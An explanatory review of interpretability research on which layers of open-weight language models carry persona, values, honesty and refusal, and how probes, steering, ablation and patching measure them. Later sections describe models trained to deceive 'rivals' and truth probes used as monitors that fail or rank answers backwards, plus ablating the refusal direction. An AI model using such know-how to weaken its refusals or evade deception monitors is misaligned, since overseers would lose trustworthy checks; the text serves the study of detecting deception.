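# Which Layers of a Language Model Carry Values, Persona and Refusal

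## How researchers read and change a trait at a given layer

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, passing each token through a stack of processing steps called layers. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and the larger Llama 3.3 70B has 80. Training on large amounts of text gives the model its general abilities, and further training turns it into an assistant with a fairly stable character, one that identifies itself as an AI, mostly tries to be truthful and refuses certain requests. To find which layers carry such traits, some researchers record the model's internal activity at a layer and try to predict the trait from it. Others alter the activity at a layer and check whether the model's behaviour changes. The two methods often point to different layers, so a statement like "layer 20 carries honesty" is hard to interpret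 without knowing which method was used.

Either approach requires the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models of roughly 2 to 80 billion parameters, which anyone can download. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) compared the behaviour of six leading models but could examine the internals of only one, Llama 3.3 70B, because four were closed and one did not meet the study's conditions. It is not yet known whether findings about layer depth apply to the largest closed models.

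### Layers and the residual stream

Inside the model, each token is a vector, a long list of numbers: 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B and 8,192 in Llama 3.3 70B. The vector begins as the token's embedding, a fixed entry that the model looks up. Each layer then adds to it twice. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block (often "MLP" in the literature) processes each token's vector separately. If h is the vector on entering a layer, then on leaving it

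h(next) = h + attention output + feed-forward output.

The feed-forward block works on the vector after the attention output has been added to it. The formula omits a rescaling step. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

This running vector is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) preferred this term to the older "embedding" because it brings out the additive structure. At any layer, the stream is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. Whatever a block writes stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it. So if an attention block writes a trace of a trait at layer 8, researchers may still find it at layer 25, and finding it there does not tell them which layer it came from.

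Relative depth is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) chose layer 12 of 32 for detecting deception in Llama 3.1 8B, a relative depth of about 0.38. In an 80-layer model, layer 12 would be at a relative depth of 0.15. Relative depth lets researchers compare models of different sizes, though two models may not do the same work at the same relative depth.

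Layer numbers need care because some authors count from 0 and others from 1. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) do both in *Persona Perspectives*, where the same layer is 24 in the main text, at 75% depth, and 25 in an appendix, at 77.5%. Authors also differ on whether "at layer 14" means before or after that layer has run. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, count from 1 and take the stream at the start of a layer, so their layer 14 is the state after 13 layers. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, count from 0 and take the stream at the end, so their layer 14 is the state after 15. In a 32-layer model that gap is 0.06 of the depth, so differences of that size between papers mean little.

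### Finding a trait in the activations

A trait direction is a vector in the same space as h along which a trait varies. The simplest way to get one is to collect activations from examples with the trait and examples without it, and subtract the averages:

v = mean of h with the trait − mean of h without it.

This vector, v, is the difference in means. For refusal, Arditi and colleagues computed it from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and every token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. They kept the vector that worked best in interventions. Dividing v by its length gives the unit vector v̂, which points in the same direction.

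The token position can matter as much as the layer, since researchers can study the same layer at different points in the text. Jalal-Kamali measured at the last token before the reply begins. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, averaged over all the tokens of the reply, so their vectors also reflect what the model has already written in character.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations at one layer. It gives each activation a score,

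score = wᵀh + b,

which means multiplying every number in h by a matching weight in w, adding up the results and shifting the total by a constant b. The difference in means can serve as w. More often researchers fit w by logistic regression, a standard method for finding a boundary between two groups. If the probe predicts the trait well on new examples, the trait is linearly accessible at that layer.

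A probe has to be tested on new examples, because it has thousands of weights and can fit almost any labels it is trained on. Jalal-Kamali had 8,192 numbers per activation and only 100 examples, so a probe could fit the training data perfectly even if the labels were meaningless. The study therefore scored the probe only on examples left out of training, and reran the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels to estimate the score expected by chance.

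A common measure for probes is AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked example with the trait gets a higher score than a randomly picked example without it. For example, ten deceptive and ten honest replies make a hundred pairs, and if the deceptive reply scores higher in 90 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC to accuracy because accuracy depends on a cut-off score, and no single cut-off suits different kinds of probe or text. However, a probe with a high AUROC may still work poorly in practice as a monitor with a fixed cut-off.

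### Changing the activations

Steering adds a multiple of the trait direction to the stream while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv.

A positive α pushes towards the trait and a negative one away from it. Ablation removes the direction instead, by subtracting whatever part of h lies along it:

h′ = h − v̂(v̂ᵀh).

As a simplified example, suppose h has two numbers instead of thousands, with h = (3, 4), and the trait direction v̂ is (1, 0). Reading h with a probe along v̂ gives a score of 3. Steering with α = 2 changes h to (5, 4), and ablation changes it to (0, 4). Both leave the second number, which stands for everything else the model represents, unchanged.

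Steering strength is hard to compare across layers. The same α is a large disturbance where the stream's values are small and a slight one where they are large, so a graph of steering effect against depth could partly reflect the stream's size. One remedy is to set the push as a fraction of the stream's typical length at each layer. Lu and colleagues do this, and so does *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), which steers at the positions of image tokens and scales the push so that equal α means an equal relative disturbance at every layer. Bajwa and Poesio instead scale the push so that a coefficient of 1 moves the average example without the trait exactly onto the average example with it. Raw strengths can't be meaningfully compared between models, because the scale of the stream can differ enormously. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average variance per dimension was about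 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model.

Researchers also tend to apply steering and ablation at different layers. Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction at one layer but removed it at every layer. Jalal-Kamali did the same, explaining that later layers can write the direction back if it is removed at only one. Removing it at every layer is a sensible way to test whether the model needs the direction at all, but it means that researchers can learn little from the usual ablation result about which layer matters.

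Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations in one run with activations saved from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. They then run the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one activation with the saved one, and check whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this at each layer shows where the information that differs between the prompts affects the answer. For a persona, the two runs could use the same question with and without an instruction to play a character.

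The result of a swap depends on its direction. Suppose a behaviour requires two components together. Copying one of them from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that doesn't won't produce the behaviour, because the other is still missing. Copying one in the opposite direction will break it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore distinguish activations that are sufficient to restore a behaviour from those that are necessary to maintain it, and warn that an activation can be either one without being the other.

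Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one place at a time has a further limit: it generally cannot reveal whether a component's effect would stay the same once another component had changed. When they tested this directly on a known circuit in GPT-2 small, the effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its usual size. That is reassuring for this circuit, but it only supplies the right name at the end of a sentence, and I would not assume that the effects behind persona or refusal are as stable.

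### Four meanings of "this layer carries the trait"

With these tools in hand, the claim that a layer carries a trait splits into four, each with its own test.

| Meaning | Experiment that tests it |
|---|---|
| The trait can be read there | Train a linear probe on that layer's activations and score it on new examples |
| Adding the trait there changes behaviour | Steer at that layer alone and judge what the model writes |
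| Removing the trait there changes behaviour | Ablate the direction at that layer alone, or patch in the layer's activation from a run without the trait |
| A component there writes the trait | Measure, patch or steer the output of a single attention or feed-forward block before it joins the stream |

A layer or direction is causally effective if adding or removing something there changes the model's behavior. Probing alone cannot establish this, because a probe may detect information that the model does not use (Belinkov 2021, *Probing Classifiers*).

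Jalal-Kamali's experiments on Llama 3.3 70B test reading, adding and removing in a single model. The prompts were 100 everyday writing requests with a mildly unkind or otherwise awkward premise. Llama responded to 42 of them with a clarifying question and to most of the rest with a straight answer. A probe on the activations just before the reply partly predicted which kind of reply would follow. Its balanced accuracy, for which 0.5 is chance, was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, and stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to 76. Some of this accuracy came from the prompts themselves, since a probe on a much smaller Llama, which had produced none of these replies, still reached 0.72.

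Jalal-Kamali computed the difference in means at layer 40 and added it there to steer the model. On 50 test prompts, the model asked clarifying questions 40% of the time without steering, 86% with the strongest positive steering, and never with the strongest negative steering. The strongest steering added a vector of length 12 in either direction, about equal to the typical residual stream norm of 12.1 at that layer. Ablating the direction cut the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction changed the wording of most replies but left the rate of clarifying questions roughly unchanged.

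These results are good evidence that the direction matters to the behaviour, but much weaker evidence about layer 40 in particular, because the probe did about equally well over half the network, steering was applied at only one layer, and the ablation covered all 80 layers. They also don't identify the component that writes the direction.

That last question needs a different measurement, because the stream at any layer mixes together everything written so far. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) therefore computed the difference in means separately for the output of each attention and feed-forward block, before it entered the stream, and steered those outputs one at a time. If only one block's output has a strong effect when steered, that block is a plausible source of the trait. A strong effect from steering the stream as a whole would not show which block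 the trait came from.

### Whose trait is it?

What counts as the trait also differs between studies. It may be something described in the text, something the prompt instructs the model to adopt, or the model's default disposition.

Probes for whether a statement is true or whether a conversation has high stakes measure properties of the text. A model has to represent dishonesty to follow a novel about a con man, so finding that representation doesn't show whether the model will lie to a user.

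Many persona studies measure a trait that the prompt requests. *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, probes each layer while the model answers under prompts that call for particular personalities. Izawa and colleagues use system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) to bring out traits such as evil or sycophancy. In such studies, the probe may detect the instruction rather than the trait. Bajwa and Poesio tried to prevent this in their deception data, where the system prompt describes the assistant as honest or deceptive but the words of the reply are identical. They trained only on the reply, leaving out the tokens that contain the label. This helps only partly, because attention can still carry the label forward into the reply. Their test results fit this explanation. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.992 on new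 scenarios where, again, only the system prompt separated honest from deceptive cases, but the best probe reached only 0.706 when the scenario was the same and the answer itself was honest or deceptive. Bajwa and Poesio attribute the gap to the second set being further from the training data, which is largely the same explanation.

To measure a default disposition, researchers have to let the model behave as it normally would. Jalal-Kamali based labels on whether Llama chose to ask or answer without being told which to do. Lu and colleagues compared the model's ordinary replies with its replies in hundreds of assigned roles, which gave them the Assistant Axis, the direction from the average role-played character to the default assistant. For refusal, Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones, after removing harmful requests the model seemed likely to accept and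 harmless ones it seemed likely to refuse. In the remaining requests, harmful text and the model's disposition to refuse occurred together, so the contrast alone cannot separate them.

The same ambiguity affects what counts as a change in behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio measured steering both by having the model judge a transcript, yes or no, and by having another model rate the steered model's own replies. In one test on real conversations, strong steering towards "high stakes" changed the model's judgements far more than its replies. It moved the yes-or-no judgement by 1.34 times the natural gap between low-stakes and high-stakes transcripts, but raised the rating of the replies only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a ten-point scale.

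The three targets are also not independent. Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial statements, with no persona in the prompt, and applied them to controversial statements while the model played an American liberal or conservative. The ratings shifted with the persona's politics. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a similar result from Gilg and colleagues, whose probe for how much a model likes a task responds strongly to creative writing in the default assistant and to phishing emails in an evil persona. A probe trained on the assistant may therefore be reading the preferences of whichever character the model is playing, so reports of the layer where probes can read "truth" or "preference" should name the character.

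## Where values, personality and honesty can be read out

Researchers disagree about which layers' activations show a model's personality. One team found that personality stands out only in the last third of the layers. Another team, using models of about the same size and partly from the same family, found that a probe could read it almost perfectly before the halfway point. Most of this disagreement comes from the choice of measure and input text, which also affects the results for moral values and honesty.

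### Persona statements separate late

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) fed short statements from 14 datasets to instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Granite 7B and Mistral 7B, which each have 32 layers. Five datasets cover the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), five cover ethical theories such as utilitarianism and moral nihilism, and four cover political views. Each contains 300 statements that fit the persona and 300 that don't. For conscientiousness, a statement about trying hard to finish tasks accurately fits, and one about often being late for meetings doesn't. A language model had written and labelled all the statements for an earlier project.

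In these prompts, the researchers give the model a sentence, with no instruction to play a character, and record the activation at the last token. The trait here is therefore a property of the text, not a disposition of the model.

At each layer, Cintas and colleagues reduced the activations to their principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and measured the distance between the fitting and non-fitting groups. For agreeableness in Llama, the distance between the groups' centres was 0.40 at layer 1 and 27.57 at layer 31, the last layer counting from 0. In all three models, the largest distances were in layers 20 to 31, a relative depth of about 0.63 and above. They concluded that large differences between personas appear only in the final third of the network.

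The distance between groups is a poor way to compare layers, however, because activation vectors usually get longer as more blocks add to them. Making every vector fifty times longer makes the gap between the groups fifty times wider without reducing their overlap. Cintas and colleagues also computed a silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. The score is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, and rescaling all the activations doesn't change it. Between layers 1 and 31, it rose for all 14 datasets in Llama and Granite but fell for all 14 in Mistral. For agreeableness, Mistral's distance grew about fiftyfold, from 0.110 to 5.403, but its silhouette score dropped from 0.370 to 0.251, so the groups spread out faster than they moved apart.

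The main finding has other weak points. Llama's silhouette scores were already between 0.50 and 0.69 at layer 1, so "only in the final third" applies to the distances but not to the overlap. In Granite, the last-layer distance was about 16 to 19 for nine datasets but 2,000 to 28,000 for the other five. A few extreme activations are a more likely cause of the larger distances than a trait hundreds of times stronger.

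A second method gives firmer evidence that persona can be read out better from late layers than from early ones. Deep Scan searches for the set of positions in the activation vector whose values are most unusual for statements that fit the persona, then uses those positions to pick out such statements. At layer 1 of Llama, it recovered 25% of the agreeable statements, and about half of what it picked out was wrong. At layer 31, it recovered 99.8%, with almost no false positives. The published comparison covers three personality datasets at only those two layers, so it doesn't show how layer 31 compares with layer 15.

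The study is best known for the overlap figures this method produced. In Llama's last layer, the five ethical personas shared 719 of the 4,096 positions (17.6%), and each had 15 to 57 positions of its own (0.4% to 1.4%). The four political personas shared 386 positions (9.4%), and each had 84 to 227 of its own (2.1% to 5.5%). The personality traits resembled the political views, with 312 shared positions and 62 to 209 unique to each trait. Cintas and colleagues infer that the model represents political views more distinctly, while its representations of ethical views have more in common.

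A political position can be unique more easily because there are four political datasets and five ethical ones, but the five personality traits show the same contrast with ethics, so the number of datasets can't fully explain it. The quality of the scan might also contribute. Its precision, the share of picked statements that really fit, was 0.77 to 0.89 for the ethical personas and 0.95 or higher for the personality traits, so the ethical sets are probably noisier. Precision was also much lower when the scan had to distinguish one persona from the others on the same topic, falling between 0.42 and 0.63 for nine of the 14. Many of the positions therefore seem to respond to something that personas on the same topic share.

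### Instructed personality levels off before the middle

*Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* tested 11 open-weight models of 6 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered questions about 1,600 topics under three instructions, to respond as an agreeable, an extraverted or a neurotic character. The paper trained a linear probe at every layer on 70% of the examples to predict which instruction the model had received, and tested it on the rest.

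They scored the probes by V-information, which measures how much the activation reduces a classifier's uncertainty about the label:

V-information = H(label) − H(label given the activation).

Each H is a classifier's average loss, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. The classifier for the first term gets a blank input, so it can only learn how common each label is. In most of the models, V-information rose quickly in roughly layers 5 to 12 and then stayed flat. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, averaged over groups of four layers, are typical. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published scores.

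| Layers | V-information | Share of the maximum | Typical probability given to the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.4174 | 38% | 0.51 |
| 4–7 | 0.8813 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 8–11 | 1.0436 | 95% | 0.95 |
| 12–15 | 1.0982 | 100% | over 0.99 |
| 16–19 | 1.0999 | 100% | over 0.99 |
| 20–23 | 1.0986 | 100% | over 0.99 |
| 24–27 | 1.0987 | 100% | over 0.99 |
| 28–31 | 1.0985 | 100% | over 0.99 |

The plateau is at a particular number. With three equally common labels and a blank input, the best a classifier can do is give each label a probability of 1/3. Its loss is then −ln(1/3) = ln 3 ≈ 1.0986. With a perfectly informative activation, it gives the correct label a probability of 1, and its loss is 0. V-information can't exceed the difference between the two:

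maximum = ln 3 − 0 ≈ 1.0986.

From layer 12 on, the probes are at this ceiling. (The published formula has base-2 logarithms, which would put the ceiling at 1.585, so the researchers almost certainly computed natural ones. The value of 1.0999 slightly exceeds the limit, presumably because they estimated the first term from a finite sample.)

The curve shows that three instructed personalities are linearly accessible from about layer 12 of 32, a relative depth of 0.38. It can't rank the later layers, because a layer where the groups are barely separable and one where they are very far apart would both score 1.0986. The paper marks the highest values in bold, but the 0.0013 lead for layers 16 to 19 isn't meaningful.

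With two classes, this number is ln 2, about 0.69. *Telling FIBS* (2026), on probes that detect sabotage, uses it more cautiously. It averages the probe scores of several layers and drops any layer whose probe has a training loss of 0.6 or more, since a constant guess would already achieve 0.69. All six layers passed, with losses of at most 0.51. A low loss can show that a layer's probe has learned something, but not which layer is best.

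Some of the other models in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* stayed below the ceiling, so their curves are more informative. The base version of Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers and no instruction training, reached 0.976 in layers 4 to 7, fell to 0.916 in layers 12 to 15 and rose to 1.075 in layers 20 to 23. GPT-J's curve rose slowly through to the last layer. Personality therefore becomes somewhat easier to read in the later layers of some models, but even in Qwen a probe could read most of it within the first third of the layers.

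### Editing at every layer

The same researchers then used their probes to change the personality of the replies. For each new token and at each layer, they checked whether the probe already assigned the activation to the target personality. If it didn't, they moved the activation along the probe's weights w, just far enough for the probe to give the target a chosen probability p:

h′ = h + (logit(p) − b − wᵀh) w / ‖w‖².

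Here logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the probe score that corresponds to p. Unlike in ordinary steering, the size of the push depends on how far each activation is from the target.

The test was hard because the prompt asked for one personality while the edit aimed at another. One prompt asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for an extraverted opinion of the Venetian island of Murano, and the edit towards neuroticism produced a reply full of sighs about broken glass and anxiety. Across all six conversions in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a separate classifier judged 44% of the edited replies to have the target personality, compared with 33% and 30% for two existing editing methods. The instruction-tuned model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell only slightly, from 64.75% to between 63.15% and 63.54%, but each reply took about three times as long.

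Success depended greatly on the starting and target traits. In the base model, only 3% of attempts to turn a neurotic character agreeable worked, compared with 49% in the opposite direction. *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* attributes the differences to distance in the middle layers, where neuroticism and agreeableness lie far apart with extraversion between them. But the distance is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why one direction worked so much more often than the other.

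These edits show that the probe directions, used together, have a causal effect. Like ablation at every layer, they do not show which layers carry the trait, since the effect might come from layer 5, layer 25 or many small changes that add up. The procedure also skips any layer where the probe's output already matches the target, so the edited layers can differ from one token to the next. Editing one layer at a time would show whether the effect comes from a single layer or from many.

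### Why the two curves differ

The same activations can produce a flat curve for probe accuracy and a steep one for the distance between groups of statements. Suppose that at layer 10 the statements that fit a persona lie near +1 along some direction and the others lie near −1, with a spread of 0.1 around each. At layer 30 the groups lie near +20 and −20, with a spread of 2. A probe classifies every statement correctly at both layers, while the distance between the groups grows from 2 to 40. The silhouette score stays the same because the distance and the spread both grow 20-fold.

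Research on questionnaire items suggests that the choice of measure accounts for much of the gap. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) used plain text as input, as Cintas and colleagues did, but trained linear classifiers to predict which Big Five trait an item was about. In every model tested, accuracy rose sharply in the early layers, reached a high level at a relative depth of about 0.2 and stayed high to the end. So with text as input, using a classifier instead of a distance moves the answer from the last third of the network to the first quarter. But the tasks differed, because Cintas and colleagues separated statements for and against the same trait. Sorting items by topic may need little more than vocabulary, since words like "shy" and "organised" point to particular traits.

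In a study of models trained to show different personalities, the differences in activations again grow larger with depth. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, trained ten versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each on 10,000 dialogues that display a high or low level of one Big Five trait. (Their "personality vector" is the resulting change in the model's weights, not a trait direction in its activations.) The training shifted the models' scores on a personality questionnaire. On a scale of 1 to 5, the original model scored 4.24 for agreeableness, while the versions trained for high and low agreeableness scored 4.69 and 1.33. The researchers then compared the original and trained models' activations on the same questionnaire items at each layer, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Similarity fell steadily with depth, and it fell further and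 less evenly after layer 16.

Some of that fall is to be expected wherever the trait sits, because each trained layer adds a small change to the stream and later layers process a stream that earlier ones have already altered. But on maths problems, Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between the original and trained models at any depth. The altered weights therefore don't disturb all text equally, and the growing gap has something to do with questions about personality. They also gave the model an explicit personality instruction, and the cosine similarity between its activations and those of the trained versions stayed above 0.90 at every layer. They take this to mean that prompting and training draw on the same representations. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because activations at one layer tend to share a large component whatever the text, which raises their cosine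 similarity.

Probe results depend on the prompt as well as the measure. A probe can score perfectly by detecting the instruction when the prompt names the personality, whereas with a bare statement the model has to work out from the meaning which side of a trait is expressed, which may take more layers. One way to separate the instruction from its effects is to include questions that leave no room for personality. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B character descriptions followed by ten questions, some calling for a personal answer and others not, such as one about the primary colours. It recorded activations at every layer, taking them at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the prompt and averaged over the reply. If a probe identifies the character equally well during an answer about primary colours, it is probably detecting the instruction.

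These studies suggest that personality becomes readable early, at a relative depth of about 0.2 to 0.4, and makes its largest difference to the activations in later layers. The second finding is less certain because it depends partly on vector length and because results from Mistral contradict it on the measure that corrects for length.

### Moral and human values

Recent studies mostly find that values can be read out best in the middle layers, though results differ greatly between model families. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) probed six models of 3 to 9 billion parameters for ten values, including equality, integrity, patriotism and curiosity. GPT-4o wrote 800 short texts per value, half of them relevant to it, and rated every token's relevance from 0 to 6. At each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict those ratings, then correlated its predictions with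 the actual ratings on new texts. In all six models, the correlation rose in the early layers, peaked in the middle ones and then declined or fluctuated.

The decline at the end need not contradict the flat personality curves, because the two kinds of probe measure different things. Zhang and colleagues probed the output of each feed-forward block before it joined the residual stream, so their curve is closer to a map of where the network adds information about values. The stream keeps what earlier blocks added, so a curve from probing it would probably decline less.

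A probe trained on general descriptions of curiosity could just detect the word "curiosity" and its synonyms, so the researchers also applied the same probes to stories that never name the value, such as one about children who find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. In every model, the probes gave higher scores to stories about their own value than to stories about the other nine. Adding the probe directions to the activations changed the models' judgements about concrete events and their choices between actions, but not their judgements about whether an abstract description concerned a given value. So whether a readable value also affects the output can depend on the task.

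Results on moral concepts differ between model families. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) draws on moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into areas such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. It computed a direction for each foundation and compared it with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network that decomposes activations into many directions, called features, each active on only a few inputs and often with a recognisable meaning. In two Llama models, the moral directions matched individual features best around layers 15 to 19 and less well afterwards. In Qwen 2.5 7B the match was good in the early and late layers and worse in between, and in Qwen3 30B it peaked in the final layers. Some of these differences may reflect the quality of the SAEs, since each layer has its own. Even so, the Llama results don't establish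 that moral concepts generally sit in the middle layers.

What the probe has to distinguish also matters. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained a probe for each of six moral foundations, such as fairness, at each of 16 layers, using moral sentences and matched neutral ones. A fairness probe trained this way detects that a sentence is about fairness, not that the model values fairness. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) comes closer to the model's own values because it separates the values a model expresses unprompted from those a system prompt tells it to express. It uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, tradition and benevolence.

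### Honesty under an instruction to lie

For honesty, researchers can check each answer against the facts. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, gave models simple claims, such as which country a city is in, and had them answer only "True" or "False". One system prompt told the model to be honest, another told it to be deceptive and assess the claim incorrectly, and a third was neutral. On plain affirmative claims, Llama 3.1 8B was right 97% of the time under the honest prompt and 10% under the deceptive one, while Gemma 2 9B was right 98% and 16% of the time. On negated claims, Gemma was still right 44% of the time under the deceptive prompt, which is close to chance.

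The researchers trained probes at every layer to predict, from the activation just before the model answered, which answer it had been told to give. They tested the probes on topics left out of training to make sure they hadn't memorised particular facts. Under all three prompts, accuracy peaked near layer 14 of 32 in Llama (relative depth 0.44) and near layer 21 of 42 in Gemma (0.50). On new kinds of sentence, which joined two claims with "and" or "or", Llama's peak moved to layer 16.

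Long and colleagues conclude that the model keeps its factual knowledge when it lies and that later layers switch the answer. The probes alone can't establish the second conclusion. Under the deceptive prompt, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe trained to predict one is a probe for the other with its labels swapped. The probe would therefore have high accuracy at layer 14 even if that layer represented only whether the claim is true.

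Comparing the prompts directly gives better evidence about the lie. The researchers averaged SAE features under each prompt and compared the averages. In Llama, the honest and deceptive averages diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, while the honest and neutral ones stayed above 0.95 in cosine similarity throughout. The honest prompt also adds words to the neutral one, so the shift isn't caused by extra wording alone. It could still come from what the added words mean, because a model that has just read "dishonest" and "deceptive" may represent those ideas without yet having prepared a false answer.

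One of their side results also bears on the persona study by Cintas and colleagues, which relied on principal components. True and false claims about cities formed separate groups in the first two principal components from about layer 8. With more varied claims, the two groups overlapped at every layer, although probes could still partly separate them. The first principal components capture whatever varies most, which in varied text is mostly wording and topic. A linear probe can therefore detect a trait at a layer where a plot of those components shows no separation.

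Deception may also be easier to detect when a model has been told to lie. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes for instructed deception scored a perfect 1.000 at all five layers tested. When the researchers applied probes trained on deceptive instructions to replies in which a model deceived spontaneously, accuracy ranged from 0.500 (chance) to 0.873, and the best layers were between 30 and 40.

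### Honesty after training to deceive

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, designed a game that separates the truth from the answer the model is supposed to give. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. Then a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for the bit. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings are assigned at random in each round. Jayabahu trained models on this game by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns rewards. A truthful answer to an ally earned 1 point, and a false answer to a rival earned 1.5.

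Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is honest, and then uses it to monitor conversations with rivals. With allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so the training data doesn't determine which one the probe learns. With rivals they are always opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the expected answer must add up to exactly 1, and a very low score for the truth means a very high score for the expected answer.

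After training that left Gemma 2 9B lying to rivals every time, a final-layer probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC for truth of 0.006, averaged over three training runs. A monitor based on that probe would rank the answers almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information about truth was still there, though a researcher who used only the first probe might conclude that the model had erased or hidden it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, as well as correctly labelled conversations with rivals, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

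In Gemma, the probe trained on allies worked well on rivals up to layer 16 and began to weaken by layer 24. In one run it dropped to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27, and stayed at 0.000 from layer 29 to layer 42. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe trained on allies was perfect on rivals only at layers 10 to 13 of 32, had reversed completely by layer 18 and ended at 0.056. But the probe trained on both groups reached 1.000 by layer 4 in Gemma and stayed there. This fits Long and colleagues' suggestion that middle layers keep the facts while later ones shift to producing the answer.

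The probe didn't reverse in two other trained models, where its final-layer scores were 0.815 and 0.969. These models had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, so they lied in only about half the rounds. This suggests that the reversal occurs in models that actually work out the opposite of the truth, although Jayabahu found no simple predictor, such as the rate of lying, that holds across models.

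The split between middle and final layers also appears during training. Jayabahu saved between 36 and 41 versions of Llama 3.1 8B from each of three training runs. The final-layer score stayed at 1.000 until the model was lying to rivals at least 90% of the time, then fell to 0.000. The middle-layer readout stayed between 0.86 and 1.000 in every saved version. The two scores use different metrics, so the layer profiles above are the safer comparison.

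### Frozen and refitted probes

To compare versions of a model, or different prompts, a researcher can train a new probe for each condition (refitting) or train one probe and keep it unchanged (a frozen probe). If refitted probes give different scores, the difference may come from the activations or only from the probes.

Jayabahu tested this with an untrained Llama 3.1 8B and 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, training the frozen probe on one reference wording, again with allies only. On the other 14, the frozen probe's final-layer scores for truth ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. Refitted probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000, and on their own those scores would suggest that certain wordings reverse the model's representation of the truth. For one wording, both probes were perfect on new conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals the refitted probe scored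 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. The usual check on a probe, its accuracy on new examples of the kind it was trained on, therefore did not reveal the refitted probe's failure.

Freezing a probe isn't always better. In a harder version of the game, the model has to infer the bit from facts in the prompt, for example that one queue holds 74 items, another holds 21, and the bit is 1 if the first queue is shorter. The frozen probe from the original game fell to 0.282 on a trained Gemma, though refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. Refitting tests whether any direction works, not just the one the frozen probe uses, so a study needs to report both results to distinguish a trait that has vanished from one that has moved.

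The harder game also addresses the original's main weakness, which is that when the prompt states the bit, a perfect probe may only be reading a copy of the input. That would explain why the probe succeeds as early as layer 4. When the model had to infer the bit, a probe trained on both groups stayed at chance up to layer 16 in Gemma, then rose to 1.000 by layer 24 of 42, a relative depth of 0.57. By layer 8, probes could already read perfectly which queue was longer and which way the rule ran, but not the answer that follows from combining them. This is one of the few results that tie a depth to a computation the model has to perform, though it comes from a model that was following instructions and lied to rivals only 55% of the time. Jayabahu's attempts to train a model to deceive reliably about an inferred bit all failed.

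Jayabahu also steered with the probe directions. In the trained Gemma that always lied to rivals, adding the direction that predicted the bit perfectly made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was longer than the typical activation. In a Gemma that had only been told to lie, steering with that direction at layer 32 gave between 37% and 52% truthful answers to rivals in rounds where the bit was 1. Steering with the direction learned from allies alone, whose predictions were reversed, gave between 16% and 93%.

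## Why a readable trait may not be one the model uses

In Jayabahu's trained Gemma, one direction predicted the secret bit perfectly, but steering with it did almost nothing to make the model truthful. This can happen because researchers train a probe separately, on a finished model, and only to predict the label. Whether later layers use the same information has no effect on that training.

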